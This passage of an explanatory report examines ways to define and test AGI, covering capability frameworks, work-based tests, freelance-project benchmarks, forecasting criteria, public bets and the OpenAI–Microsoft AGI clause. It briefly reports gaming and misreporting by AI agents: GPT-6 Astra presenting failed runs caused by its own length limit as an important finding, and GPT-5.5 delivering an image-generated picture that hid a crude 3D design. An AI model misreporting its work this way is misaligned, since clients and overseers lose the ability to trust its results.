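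Levels of AGI compares a system with skilled adults, while the newer framework uses a representative sample of adults. This makes Levels of AGI stricter about specialised tasks. Most adults in Britain cannot translate Japanese, for example, so a system with very little skill could beat the median of a representative sample. To beat the median skilled adult, it would have to translate better than half of the people who know how. The newer framework is better suited to basic abilities that nearly everyone uses. It also describes how to test a system, whereas Levels of AGI names its levels without supplying tests for them, but it does not specify which profile would count as AGI.

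Burnell and colleagues show three hypothetical profiles and tested no real system. They acknowledge that good tests are scarce for several of the faculties. In *Measuring progress toward AGI* (2026), Burnell and Kelly announced a public contest on Kaggle to develop tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, with $200,000 in prizes and winners due to be announced on 1 June 2026. So in March 2026, adequate tests were missing for about half of the profile.

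The framework also treats memory differently from the AGI score. Burnell and colleagues want to assess the whole system, including any built-in tools, because companies rarely disclose how the parts work and because people use them together. They care about what the system accomplishes, regardless of how, so they would credit it with remembering if a harness stored notes every evening and the system used them correctly the next morning. Hendrycks and colleagues would suspect a workaround. A long enough test can settle part of this disagreement. If notes are a poor substitute for memory, the system should begin to forget or contradict itself after several weeks of work, and the examiner can mark that failure without knowing how the memory is built.

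### What human tests measure in a machine

A test that measures one ability in people may measure another in a machine. Psychologists ask people to repeat lists of digits because human working memory is small, and how many digits a person can repeat is related to their performance on other tasks. A language model can look back at the list in its input, so the same task can be trivial for it. GPT-4 got full marks for textual working memory, but only four out of ten for mathematics and none for on-the-spot reasoning.

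A list of abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory can also miss abilities that nearly all adults have but a machine might lack, such as continuing to pursue the same purpose after an interruption. Psychologists derived the theory by analysing which test scores rise and fall together across many people, and this method can overlook abilities that vary little from person to person. Google DeepMind's list is less exposed to this problem because it also draws on brain imaging, experiments and studies of patients who have lost a particular faculty.

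Some items may not test the intended ability. In an online discussion of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper, one forum user gave DeepSeek several picture questions without the pictures. The model answered the first correctly in two of three attempts, apparently because the wording contained enough clues. The same user estimated that about 30 per cent of the example problems came from old sample examinations, which were probably in the models' training data. This was an informal check of a few questions, so it does not show how much such items affect GPT-5's score.

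Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate the risk of contamination and advise examiners to rephrase questions or use different ones of the same kind. Examiners could catch the other fault by giving the system each picture question without its picture and discarding the questions it can still answer.

The AGI score excludes physical skill. Google DeepMind's framework includes movement under generation, but the framework is about cognition, so a high percentile there would not show that a robot could repair a tap. Both schemes also test abilities separately, although real tasks combine them. A system could pass separate tests of reading, planning and vision and still fail to notice that a client's drawing contradicts the written instructions.

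### Work as the test

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford University, proposed the employment test, which measures progress towards human-level AI by the share of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. The test covers a huge range of abilities without requiring a theory of intelligence, and it comes close to OpenAI's definition of AGI. Its weakness is that a set of narrow programs, each built for one job, might pass together even if none of them could learn a second job. A judge must therefore require one system to do all the work.

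Steve Wozniak's coffee test replaces the range of jobs with a single task, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Kitchens vary so much that a robot could not pass by repeating a fixed list of movements. But a developer could train a robot in thousands of kitchens until a new one was similar to those it had already seen, and that robot might be unable to do a different task, such as making toast. The test is more convincing if the judge changes the drink or the equipment at the last moment.

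In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Andrew Ng describes the Turing-AGI Test, a work-based variant of the Turing test. The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and video-calling software. A judge designs several days of work without revealing the tasks beforehand. For instance, the candidate might train as a call-centre operator, then take calls and receive feedback. The machine passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person.

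Ng argues that this matches what the public understands by AGI. It also prevents developers from tuning a model to a published set of questions. The training period is the most valuable part, because it shows whether the system can learn a job from instruction and correction, as a new employee does. A test that lasts several days also shows whether the system remembers what its trainer said days earlier.

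Passing one job is weak evidence that a system can do most others. Suppose a system can do a fraction *q* of all suitable jobs, and judges draw jobs at random. The chance that it passes *k* jobs in a row is q^k. A system that can do half of all jobs has a 50 per cent chance of passing one test, but about a 3 per cent chance of passing five. For a system that can do 80 per cent of jobs, the judges would need 14 jobs to bring the chance of passing them all below 5 per cent. At a week each, that would take more than three months, which may be acceptable for a claim as important as AGI.

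Judges also need to decide how well the machine must perform. No one is a skilled accountant, animator and call-centre operator at once, so a machine that had to reach professional quality in all 14 jobs would need to be more versatile than any person. For Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, a fairer comparison is with educated adults who are new to each job and receive the same training. The professional standard suits OpenAI's definition better, because that definition requires the system to outperform the people who do the work.

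### Results on real projects

No one has published results from Ng's test. The closest large study of real work is the Remote Labor Index, developed by Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including architectural plans, animations, music and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI system receives the client's instructions and files. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

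When the index appeared, the best system succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In less than eight months the record rose to 15.8 per cent, as the Center for AI Safety reported in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5 set that record, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 with 6.3 per cent. An earlier figure of 16.1 per cent for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before testers could finish. If the model had failed all the remaining projects, its score would have been 14.6 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

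Part of the increase may come from better working conditions. The first systems had a budget of $30 per project. Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised drafts until it approved one. These conditions are closer to how a company would use the model, but they make it hard to tell how much the models themselves improved.

Scale Labs studied the earlier failures and found poor quality in 45.6 per cent of cases and incomplete work in 35.7 per cent, with some projects having both faults. The newer systems fail in less obvious ways. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom as a 3D model and produce a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good enough that a client who saw nothing else would have accepted it, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D design itself was crude and misshapen.

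The human standard is stricter than it seems. The organisers began with 550 projects and kept 240 after checking that they were complete and of professional quality, so the freelancers succeeded on every project by construction. In ordinary life, some freelancers miss the deadline or deliver work that the client rejects. Hiring a second freelancer for each project and judging the results in the same way would give a proper human baseline. That baseline would certainly be below 100 per cent, but probably still far above 15.8 per cent.

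Epoch AI tests newer models on its own employees' work, such as planning research and designing graphics. This began when one of its researchers gave AI agents his own regular tasks, and they failed all of them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* recommends this approach because it shows how close AI is to doing an actual job. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, whereas an employee has to meet all of them.

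Astra's errors included one that a careful researcher would be expected to catch. In a trial experiment, it set such a low limit on answer length that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues found that systems did best on clearly defined tasks such as programming, and worse when they had to use judgement or infer a style from examples. Hong (2026) covered six models in a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for employees.

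These results come from one small research organisation, whose staff judge the work that machines might take over from them. The organisation removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and now uses AI for part of that work. A test that drops each task once a machine can do it will always show machines failing, so the removed tasks have to be counted as well to see how much of the job AI can do.

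Neither test covers a whole job. The Remote Labor Index leaves out physical work, projects that involve talking to the client, and work whose success takes months to assess. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), Brand and Burnham conclude that even high scores on the index and two similar benchmarks would not show that AI could take over digital professions from end to end, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. An architect, for example, spends much of the job finding out what the client wants before anyone writes the instructions.

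In a wider but shallower survey, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on over 6,000 tasks from experienced workers. The results suggest that AI is improving gradually across many kinds of work, with little evidence of sudden jumps in a few areas. If this continues, a judge should not expect an obvious day on which machines become able to work. But the researchers selected text-based tasks that language models could attempt, so the survey cannot show which abilities models lack altogether.

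### Half the time and every time

Two very different systems can have the same success rate. One might always succeed on the same 16 projects out of 100 and always fail on the rest. Another might have a 16 per cent chance on each project. An employer could give the first system those 16 projects without checking its work, but could not rely on the second for any project. Running every project once would not distinguish the two systems. If testers ran every project twice, the first system would succeed both times on 16 projects and the second on only two or three.

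Reliability matters more when each step depends on the one before. If a month's bookkeeping has 20 such steps, a system that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete only 36 per cent of months without error (0.95^20). To complete 90 per cent of months without error, it must get each step right about 99.5 per cent of the time. Going from completing a task half the time to completing it nearly always may therefore require much more progress than going from never completing it to completing it half the time.

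Epoch's 65 per cent is an average across requirements, and it has the same problem as an average across abilities, because one serious fault can make a client reject otherwise excellent work. If a task had ten requirements and a system had an independent 65 per cent chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten in about 1 per cent of attempts.

Repeated attempts can make an unreliable system useful if someone can recognise the good ones. A system that succeeds half the time will produce at least one success in four independent attempts about 94 per cent of the time. In mathematics, a proof checker can easily identify that success, but checking most professional work takes skill and time. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to agree with human evaluators on older models. It then passed far too many projects by newer models. For GPT-5.5, it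 passed 17.9 per cent, while people had accepted 6.3 per cent. To catch GPT-5.5's false bathroom picture, the judge would have had to open the design in the right program and inspect it, which current systems also do poorly.

Researchers often summarise reliability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a system completes at a chosen success rate, usually 50 per cent. This works well for programming, where longer tasks are harder for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, however, success did not fall as projects became longer. Current models can produce some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they cannot transcribe music that a skilled musician would write down quickly. A time horizon measured on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to whether a system could do office work in general.

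### Ability and adoption

An alternative to these tests is to see whether employers replace people with machines. Adoption is harder to fake than a benchmark score, but it depends on much besides ability. The law may require a licensed doctor to sign a prescription, however good the machine's advice is. An insurer may refuse to cover an AI system's mistakes, and customers may prefer to deal with a person. An AGI could therefore exist for years before most workplaces used it. Conversely, a company may replace its telephone staff with a bad chatbot because it costs almost nothing.

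Price can delay adoption even where the law and customers allow it. If Fable 5 used its full $150 budget on every project in the index, each accepted project would cost about $950, including the cost of the rejected ones, compared with the freelancers' average price of $632.60. The real cost was probably lower, since most projects did not reach the limit, but a client would also have to pay somebody to check the results.

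OpenAI's definition requires systems to "outperform" people at work, and a system can do that before any employer uses it. Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence against a claim of AGI unless the usual obstacles to adoption are absent, as they mostly are inside AI companies. These companies have unlimited access to their own models, know them well and need no licence to use them for accounts, design or customer support. If such a company claims that its system outperforms people at most work but keeps hiring for those jobs, a judge can ask what the new employees do that the system cannot.

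## Writing the criteria down in advance

A judge who decides what counts as AGI only after seeing a system's results can find a reason to accept or reject almost any system. Forecasters, gamblers and lawyers have tried to prevent this by writing resolution criteria in advance, which state when a question, bet or contract clause counts as settled. Many of these criteria have proved inadequate, often because a task that seemed to require general intelligence turned out not to.

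### The chess precedent

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Open Philanthropy's review of the history of AI forecasts (2016) suggests that this idea encouraged some early researchers to expect human-level machines within a couple of decades. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

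It took forty years, until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. It tried each legal move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, and scored the resulting positions with a formula its engineers had tuned. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", pointed out that chess programs depend on the limited number of lines worth following at each turn. The method worked very well for chess but gave the machine no other mental ability.

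Douglas Hofstadter also expected a champion chess program to have wider abilities. According to the wiki entry *Douglas Hofstadter*, he predicted in 1979 that an AI able to beat a grandmaster could also decide that chess was boring. This was a natural assumption when the only known good chess players were people.

### The AI effect

When a machine masters a task, people often conclude that the task never required intelligence. This is the "AI effect", which the computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." The historian Pamela McCorduck complained in 1979 that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good draughts, many critics said it was not thinking (quoted in Willison, 2024). If she is right, critics change the standard each time a machine meets it, so no machine can ever succeed.

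Bayes' rule shows when the complaint is fair. The judge in the earlier example gives a system a 10 per cent chance of being an AGI and thinks that an AGI would pass the test 90 per cent of the time. If a narrow system would pass only 5 per cent of the time, a pass raises the judge's estimate from 10 to 67 per cent. If a narrow system would pass 60 per cent of the time, the estimate rises only to about 14 per cent. A judge in 1958 could reasonably have used a figure near 5 per cent for chess, since nobody had shown that a narrow program could play well. By 1997 Deep Blue's engineers could explain exactly how a narrow program did so, which justified giving a chess victory less weight.

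A critic who gives a test less weight only because a machine has passed it, without identifying how a narrow system could pass, is evading the result. ARC Prize gave a proper reason for replacing its older puzzles when it said that developers could train on similar ones. People can dispute how much that training helped, but the claim is about how narrow systems pass, and evidence can count for or against it.

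A judge can also allow from the start for the possibility that a narrow system could pass in a way nobody has discovered yet. If 5 and 60 per cent seem equally likely as the narrow system's pass rate, the judge should use their average, 32.5 per cent. A pass then raises the estimated probability that the system is general to about 24 per cent. Writing this figure down beforehand leaves the judge less room to change how much the test counts after seeing the result.

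Dismissing tests one at a time can also hide their combined weight. Passing five independent tests, each with a narrow pass rate of 60 per cent, would raise the estimate from 10 to 46 per cent. But the tests are not independent if a developer has drilled one system on all of them, so five passes may then provide little more evidence than one.

### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

The most closely watched criteria belong to two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. An early copy of the easier question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, defines AGI as a single system that can do four things that a typical college-educated person can easily do. The question is now titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Metaculus kept the tasks but no longer calls a system that can do them "AGI", so readers can at least see what changed.

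**Conversation.** The system must reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver Loebner Prize, which was for a program that judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation. Nobody won the silver prize, and the annual chatbot contest that offered it has not taken place since 2019, so someone would have to choose a substitute test.

To meet the language criterion, the system must score at least 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for example, "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Writers of such questions hoped that only a reader with common sense could answer them.

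**Mathematics.** The system must reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. Its training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams.

The system must explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1980s Atari game, with less than 100 hours of play and seeing only the screen. The player has to collect keys and avoid traps, and long stretches pass without any reward, so a program that learns from its score gets little guidance.

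The system must also be "unified". It should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for instance, or report its progress during the game. This condition excludes four specialised programs joined together, a kind of system that the employment test did not rule out.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, counted three of the four tasks as done, according to Blockchain.News' *Metaculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited the conversation to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, which left only the Atari game. This count is generous. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute test when told to act as a terse teenager, and whether that is equivalent to the Loebner silver award is debatable. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 reported just under 90 per cent on the original Winograd schemas and about 78 per cent on WinoGrande, a larger set named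 in the Metaculus question. Mollick also counted passes by three different models, but Metaculus requires a single system. Newer models are surely better at all three tasks, but someone still has to show that one system can pass them all.

The SAT condition may be impossible to check. Old exam papers are widely available online, and companies do not publish their training data, so an outsider cannot confirm that a model has seen fewer than ten. The Atari task has become easier to pass for the wrong reason, because Metaculus limits how long the system may play but not how many walkthroughs it may have read. No leading language model seems to have met the Atari condition in a published run. Specialised programs have explored the whole game, but only after far more than 100 hours of play.

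Metaculus accepts either a demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets the criteria, so a company could settle the question with a press release. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

### Metaculus's "general AI"

The harder question requires tasks that at least some humans can do, rather than tasks that are easy for a graduate. In Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on a play-money prediction market, the conversation requirement is a two-hour adversarial Turing test. Participants can exchange text, images and audio, and the judges are instructed to ask interesting and difficult questions.

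The exam requirement uses a set of multiple-choice questions that Dan Hendrycks and others published in 2020, covering 57 subjects. The system must average 90 per cent and score at least 75 per cent in every subject. Leading models have exceeded the required average for some time. The minimum for each subject is a problem because some of the questions are faulty. Researchers who checked a sample of the virology questions in 2024 found errors in 57 per cent of them, so even someone with perfect knowledge of virology might score below 75 per cent. The coding requirement is 90 per cent on interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. Those problems have also been public for years, so a pass is weaker evidence now than it would have been in 2021.

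Finally, the system must control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from ordinary printed instructions. No public demonstration of this seems to exist. The task combines reading, vision and dexterity, but a system that exceeded every human at intellectual work would not count as "general AI" if nobody had built a robot dexterous enough for it to use. This requirement fits Hassabis's definition of AGI but conflicts with the definition given by Hendrycks and colleagues.

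None of these tasks measures how the system acquires a new skill. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid model that cannot create new capabilities for itself could pass them all. Traders put the chance that the question is too weak at 76 per cent, but so few people traded that the figure is weak evidence.

### How the forecast dates moved

The table gives the median date that Metaculus users expected for each question.

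| When users were asked | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |

The August figures come from Metaculus and its *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The October date for weakly general AI comes from the page of the question's author, Anthony, and the July dates come from the site's own list of AGI questions. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* reproduces an even earlier Metaculus median, 18 October 2025, but no system had qualified by that day.

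Between August 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, even though models improved rapidly. The date for general AI moved by only three months. Forecasters are probably predicting when somebody will run an old Atari game under the right conditions and persuade Metaculus to accept the result, since they are unlikely to have become more pessimistic about AI's ability to handle pronouns and school mathematics. One trader on Manifold had already bet against an early date because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified" condition. The median alone cannot confirm this, but the explanation shows why a forecast date is a poor measure of how close AGI is unless one reads the criteria.

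The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. Its definition is much stricter, requiring a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median chance of 80 per cent that most panellists will agree that AGI exists before 2100. Assuming they do, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of accurate predictions, in 2047.

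The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives at all, which the typical expert thinks is 80 per cent likely. Allowing for the possibility that it never comes, the typical expert gives roughly a 40 per cent chance (half of 80) of AGI by 2050. This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people. The same person could consistently expect a machine to finish an Atari game soon and to surpass excellent lawyers, editors and therapists much later, so the 22 years between 2028 and 2050 do not show that Metaculus users and FRI's experts disagree about technology. FRI thinks recent benchmark results show that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

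FRI also uses a different kind of judge, a panel. Agreement among panellists cannot become obsolete as an exam can, because they may consider whatever evidence exists at the time. But each panellist can privately raise the standard, so this method does nothing to limit the AI effect.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, agreed to a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. Under the terms they set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They chose four tasks for ordinary adults, two for experts and four at the limit of human ability.

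| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film, know when to laugh and answer questions about it; do the same for a new novel; write accurate, engaging short biographies and obituaries; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language |
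| Limit of human ability | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Eight passes require at least two of the four hardest tasks. Even if AI can do all the easier tasks and translate proofs, Brundage still needs it to produce a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery. One reader commented that such work goes well beyond what he would expect of an AGI. Marcus and Brundage claim only that eight passes would be strong evidence of generality, not that fewer would disprove it. If AGI is defined by what educated adults can do, a system could pass fewer than eight tasks and still be an AGI.

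Under their unusually clear rules on cost, a task counts if AI could do it with modest resources, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried. This avoids the problem that Metaculus has with its Atari game, but the judges must estimate what an untried system could do. The rules allow some tailoring to each task, but not ten separate systems. Both men must approve the judges, who have broad discretion and may take months to decide.

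They have already amended two of the tasks. The task on proofs originally covered any proof in the literature, and the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about its setup. It now uses 20 papers that rely on theorems already in formal libraries, or close to them, and the AI must translate all 20 correctly. A system with a 97 per cent chance of translating each paper correctly would succeed on all 20 only about 54 per cent of the time (0.97^20). The other amended task now requires obituaries of the length and quality of those in *The New York Times*.

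Brundage has staked $20,000 and Marcus $2,000. At those odds, a gambler in Brundage's position would need a 91 per cent chance of winning (20 ÷ 22) to break even. But the money goes to charity, and each man has promised to donate his stake whoever wins. The winner chooses only where the loser's donation goes. Marcus asks readers not to infer his estimate of the chances from the odds.

In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. At the end of that year, Taylor judged in *2025 in AI predictions* that AI could perhaps pass the reading task but not any four of the ten. In 2026, Astra's scores on unfamiliar games helped Brundage's case on video games, and the large Lean proofs helped it on translating mathematics. The Navier–Stokes proof could help with the discovery task, but the judges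 would have to decide whether a mathematical result counts as a scientific discovery and whether, given OpenAI's steering, there was "little or no human involvement". No panel appears to have ruled on any of the tasks, and the bet remains open until the end of 2027.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft's 2019 contract once made large sums depend on the arrival of AGI. The contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. It defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), but refers to "a highly autonomous system" in the singular. Microsoft's commercial rights covered only technology from before AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain from announcing AGI early and Microsoft from denying that it had arrived.

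"Most economically valuable work" is hard to verify, and a later agreement reportedly added a financial test. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information that AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants can measure profit, but a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions, and an AGI might lose money for years. The test also concerned the ability to generate those profits, so OpenAI and Microsoft could have argued about forecasts rather than actual earnings.

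In October 2025 the companies introduced an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI both published the terms. The panel's decision would have affected:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, which lasted until AGI
- OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments, which would continue until the panel verified AGI
- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

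Microsoft's basic right to use OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 regardless, and would include models developed after AGI.

A panel is better than letting OpenAI decide alone, but The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies did not say who would sit on it, what evidence it would consider or what definition it would apply. Without knowing the criteria, outsiders could not check the panel's verdict. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* argued that the secrecy and the sums at stake made a legal dispute almost inevitable. In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the contract's definition and procedure were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026).

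Two months later the companies replaced the uncertain event with dates. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft's licence lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue until 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Neither announcement mentions AGI or the panel. Willison infers from the wording on payments that the clause has been dropped, and The Decoder also reported this. The full amended contract is not public, but the announced terms support them. As far as those terms show, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI would no longer change what either company owes the other.

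Anyone who needs a contract to end predictably can sensibly use a date instead of criteria, but a date doesn't help a regulator who wants a rule to apply when a machine reaches a certain level of ability.

### Whether an agreed test can sound an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event before AGI will make everyone agree that it is near. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which smoke entered a room where people were filling in forms. Three quarters of the participants who were alone reported the smoke, but only 10 per cent did when two actors in the room ignored it. People look at others to decide whether a sign is serious, and those others look calm while they do the same.

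A fire alarm gets people to leave a building, even though smoke is often better evidence of a fire. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky thinks there will be no such alarm for AGI, partly because even the people closest to an invention misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. People will also be able to dismiss each advance in AI as not the real thing.

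At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of experts to name the least impressive feat they were very sure AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, one panellist said that no system would score 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas. A few months later, scores rose sharply, though not yet to 80 per cent. Such schemas are now the least demanding part of Metaculus's easier question.

People have to install fire alarms before there is a fire, and a sceptic and an enthusiast can likewise agree on a test in advance, as Kurzweil and Kapor did in 2002 and Marcus and Brundage did in 2024. A pass would then be public, and the sceptic's earlier agreement would make it hard to call the test trivial. This answers Yudkowsky's point about social pressure, since nobody has to be the first to say that the result matters.

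Such an agreement binds only the people who made it, so a government or a rival company can ignore it. It can also fail to register progress. Most of Metaculus's tasks for "weakly general AI" were arguably within reach years ago, but one remained, so Metaculus did not declare a result. If the test marks AGI itself, a pass comes too late to serve as a warning. Anyone who wants time to prepare needs to choose a lower threshold, such as learning one unfamiliar job, and say beforehand what they will do when a system reaches it.

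### How to draft a question

The failures above suggest seven decisions to make before anyone sees a result.

1. **Definition.** Name the definition of AGI in use, and state what a pass would show. Write down how often an AGI and a narrow system would each be likely to pass.
2. **Tasks.** Say who will create them, when, and how many the system must complete. A requirement to pass everything lets one outdated task block the whole question.
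3. **Comparison group.** Describe the people, their preparation and the score to beat, and count those who fail. Khoja does this well in a forecast about judging chess players who touch one piece and move another. The system must be about as reliable as a careful person who knows the rules, and must miss fewer than 1 per cent of blatant violations.
4. **Permitted tools.** Fix the harness, software, internet access, budget, number of attempts and amount of human help. Require one unmodified system throughout.
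5. **Judge.** Name the judges and their replacements, and do not let one side choose the majority.
6. **Deadline.** Say whether the ability has to exist by that date or whether someone must have demonstrated it, and what happens if nobody runs the test.
7. **Broken tests.** Say what would make a task invalid, who decides, and which reserve task replaces it. The judges should decide before they know how the machine did.

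The table applies them to the question of whether a single AI system will learn three newly invented board games about as well as adults do with the same practice.

| Decision | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Definition | Chollet's, based on learning efficiency. A pass is evidence that the system learns new strategy games as efficiently as people, and does not establish AGI by itself. |
| Tasks | Three games for two players, each with four pages of rules, some element of chance and no draws. Designers write them after the developer has finished the model. The system must pass on all three. |
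| Comparison group | For each game, 30 adults from the general population, who receive a bonus for every win. They and the system read the rules and play ten practice games against other beginners. |
| Permitted tools | Written notes and a record of the practice games. No internet, running of code or human help. Each player has an hour of thinking time per game. |
| Judge | Three referees. The developer names one, a sceptic names one, and those two choose the third. |
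| Deadline | The matches must finish by 31 December 2028. If nobody holds them, the result is "not tested". |
| Broken tests | The referees replace a game if the adults' practice reveals a contradiction in the rules or a simple strategy that always wins, or if a published game is nearly identical. Two reserve games stay sealed. |

For each of the three games, the system plays two scored matches against each adult, moving first in one of them, for a total of 60. Before facing each adult, it returns to the state saved at the end of practice, so that it cannot gain experience that the adults lack. It passes a game if it wins at least 24 of the 60 matches. Requiring 30 wins would be too strict, because a system as good as its opponents would fall short by chance nearly half the time. With a threshold of 24, that system has about a 95 per cent chance of passing one game and about an 87 per cent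 chance of passing all three. A weaker system that wins only 30 per cent of its matches has about a 6 per cent chance of passing one game and almost no chance of passing all three.

The ban on running code stops a model from winning as Deep Blue did, by searching millions of positions. With code, a model might turn the rules into a simulator and beat beginners by calculation. Writing such a program unaided would be impressive, and the referees could hold separate matches with code allowed. But the people in the comparison group have no computer, so a win using code would not show that the model had learnt the game with the same means.

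A system might also win by reading the rules well and learn nothing from practice. Epoch AI had models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game, to test whether they learned from experience, and *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little evidence of improvement. The referees should therefore also test copies of the system, and a separate group of adults, that have read the rules but not practised. If practice raises the adults' share of wins from 35 to 50 per cent but the machine wins 50 per cent with or without it, the machine has passed the question as written, but the report of the result should state that its skill did not come from practice.

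Both sides should record their estimates before the first match. Suppose they agree that an AGI would pass 87 per cent of the time and that a narrow system, trained on thousands of published board games, would pass 20 per cent of the time. A pass would then raise a 10 per cent estimate that the system is an AGI to about 33 per cent. If someone later showed that such training nearly always produces a pass, the pass would stay on the record, but anyone using it as evidence of AGI would have to replace the 20 per cent with a higher figure.

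## Judging a real claim: GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

In the first week of September 2026, two technology executives said that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. Neither had said beforehand what would count as AGI, so anyone judging the claim has to choose a definition after seeing the results. It is safest to use definitions that other people published before Astra's release and to judge the claim separately against each.

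### What Brockman and Huang said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the Astra press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He left others to decide whether Astra met their own definition. He also told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI.

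Brockman was less specific in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which took place before the launch. He said that "we're into the AGI era now", but that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the one before Astra, Astra itself or the next one. He was giving an opinion about roughly when AGI arrives, and committed himself to very little about Astra.

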